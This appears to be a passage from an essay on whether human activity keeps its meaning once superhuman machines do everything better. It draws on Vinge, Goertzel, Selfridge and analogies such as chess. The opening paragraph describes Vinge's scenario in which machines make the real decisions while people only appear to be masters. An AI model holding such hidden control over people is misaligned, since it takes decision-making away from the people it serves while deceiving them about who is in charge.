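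Vinge had a similar worry about the best outcome he could imagine. In it, people who wanted to would become their own successors. The machines would be kind to those who stayed as they were, and might even give them "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". If this was only an appearance, these people would be safe and perhaps happy, but the machines would be making the decisions.

Goertzel is more optimistic. He expects that superhuman machines could easily supply a few billion people with food, national parks and flying cars, which would free those people for social, spiritual, intellectual and creative pursuits. Whether they would find these pursuits worthwhile depends on why people do such things now.

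People often do things without being the best at them, or even good. Millions of people play chess although a phone can beat the world champion, and amateur choirs sing music that is available in far better recordings. Students work through proofs that mathematicians found centuries ago, and many enjoy it. Almost nobody alive today has made an important invention, and most people don't think this makes their lives pointless. People who enjoy inventing could likewise continue even if machines do everything better.

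This reply works well for activities that people value for their own sake, but less well for work they value because others need it. Oliver Selfridge, an early AI researcher, suggested in the same 1962 book as Good's essay that being unemployed was harder than most jobs and should be paid accordingly. If the pay was high enough, he wrote, people would give up half of it to have a job. He was partly joking, but many people do want their work to matter to someone else. A medical researcher who has spent ten years looking for a cure would be delighted if a machine found it tomorrow. They could go on studying the disease out of curiosity, but patients would no longer need their research.
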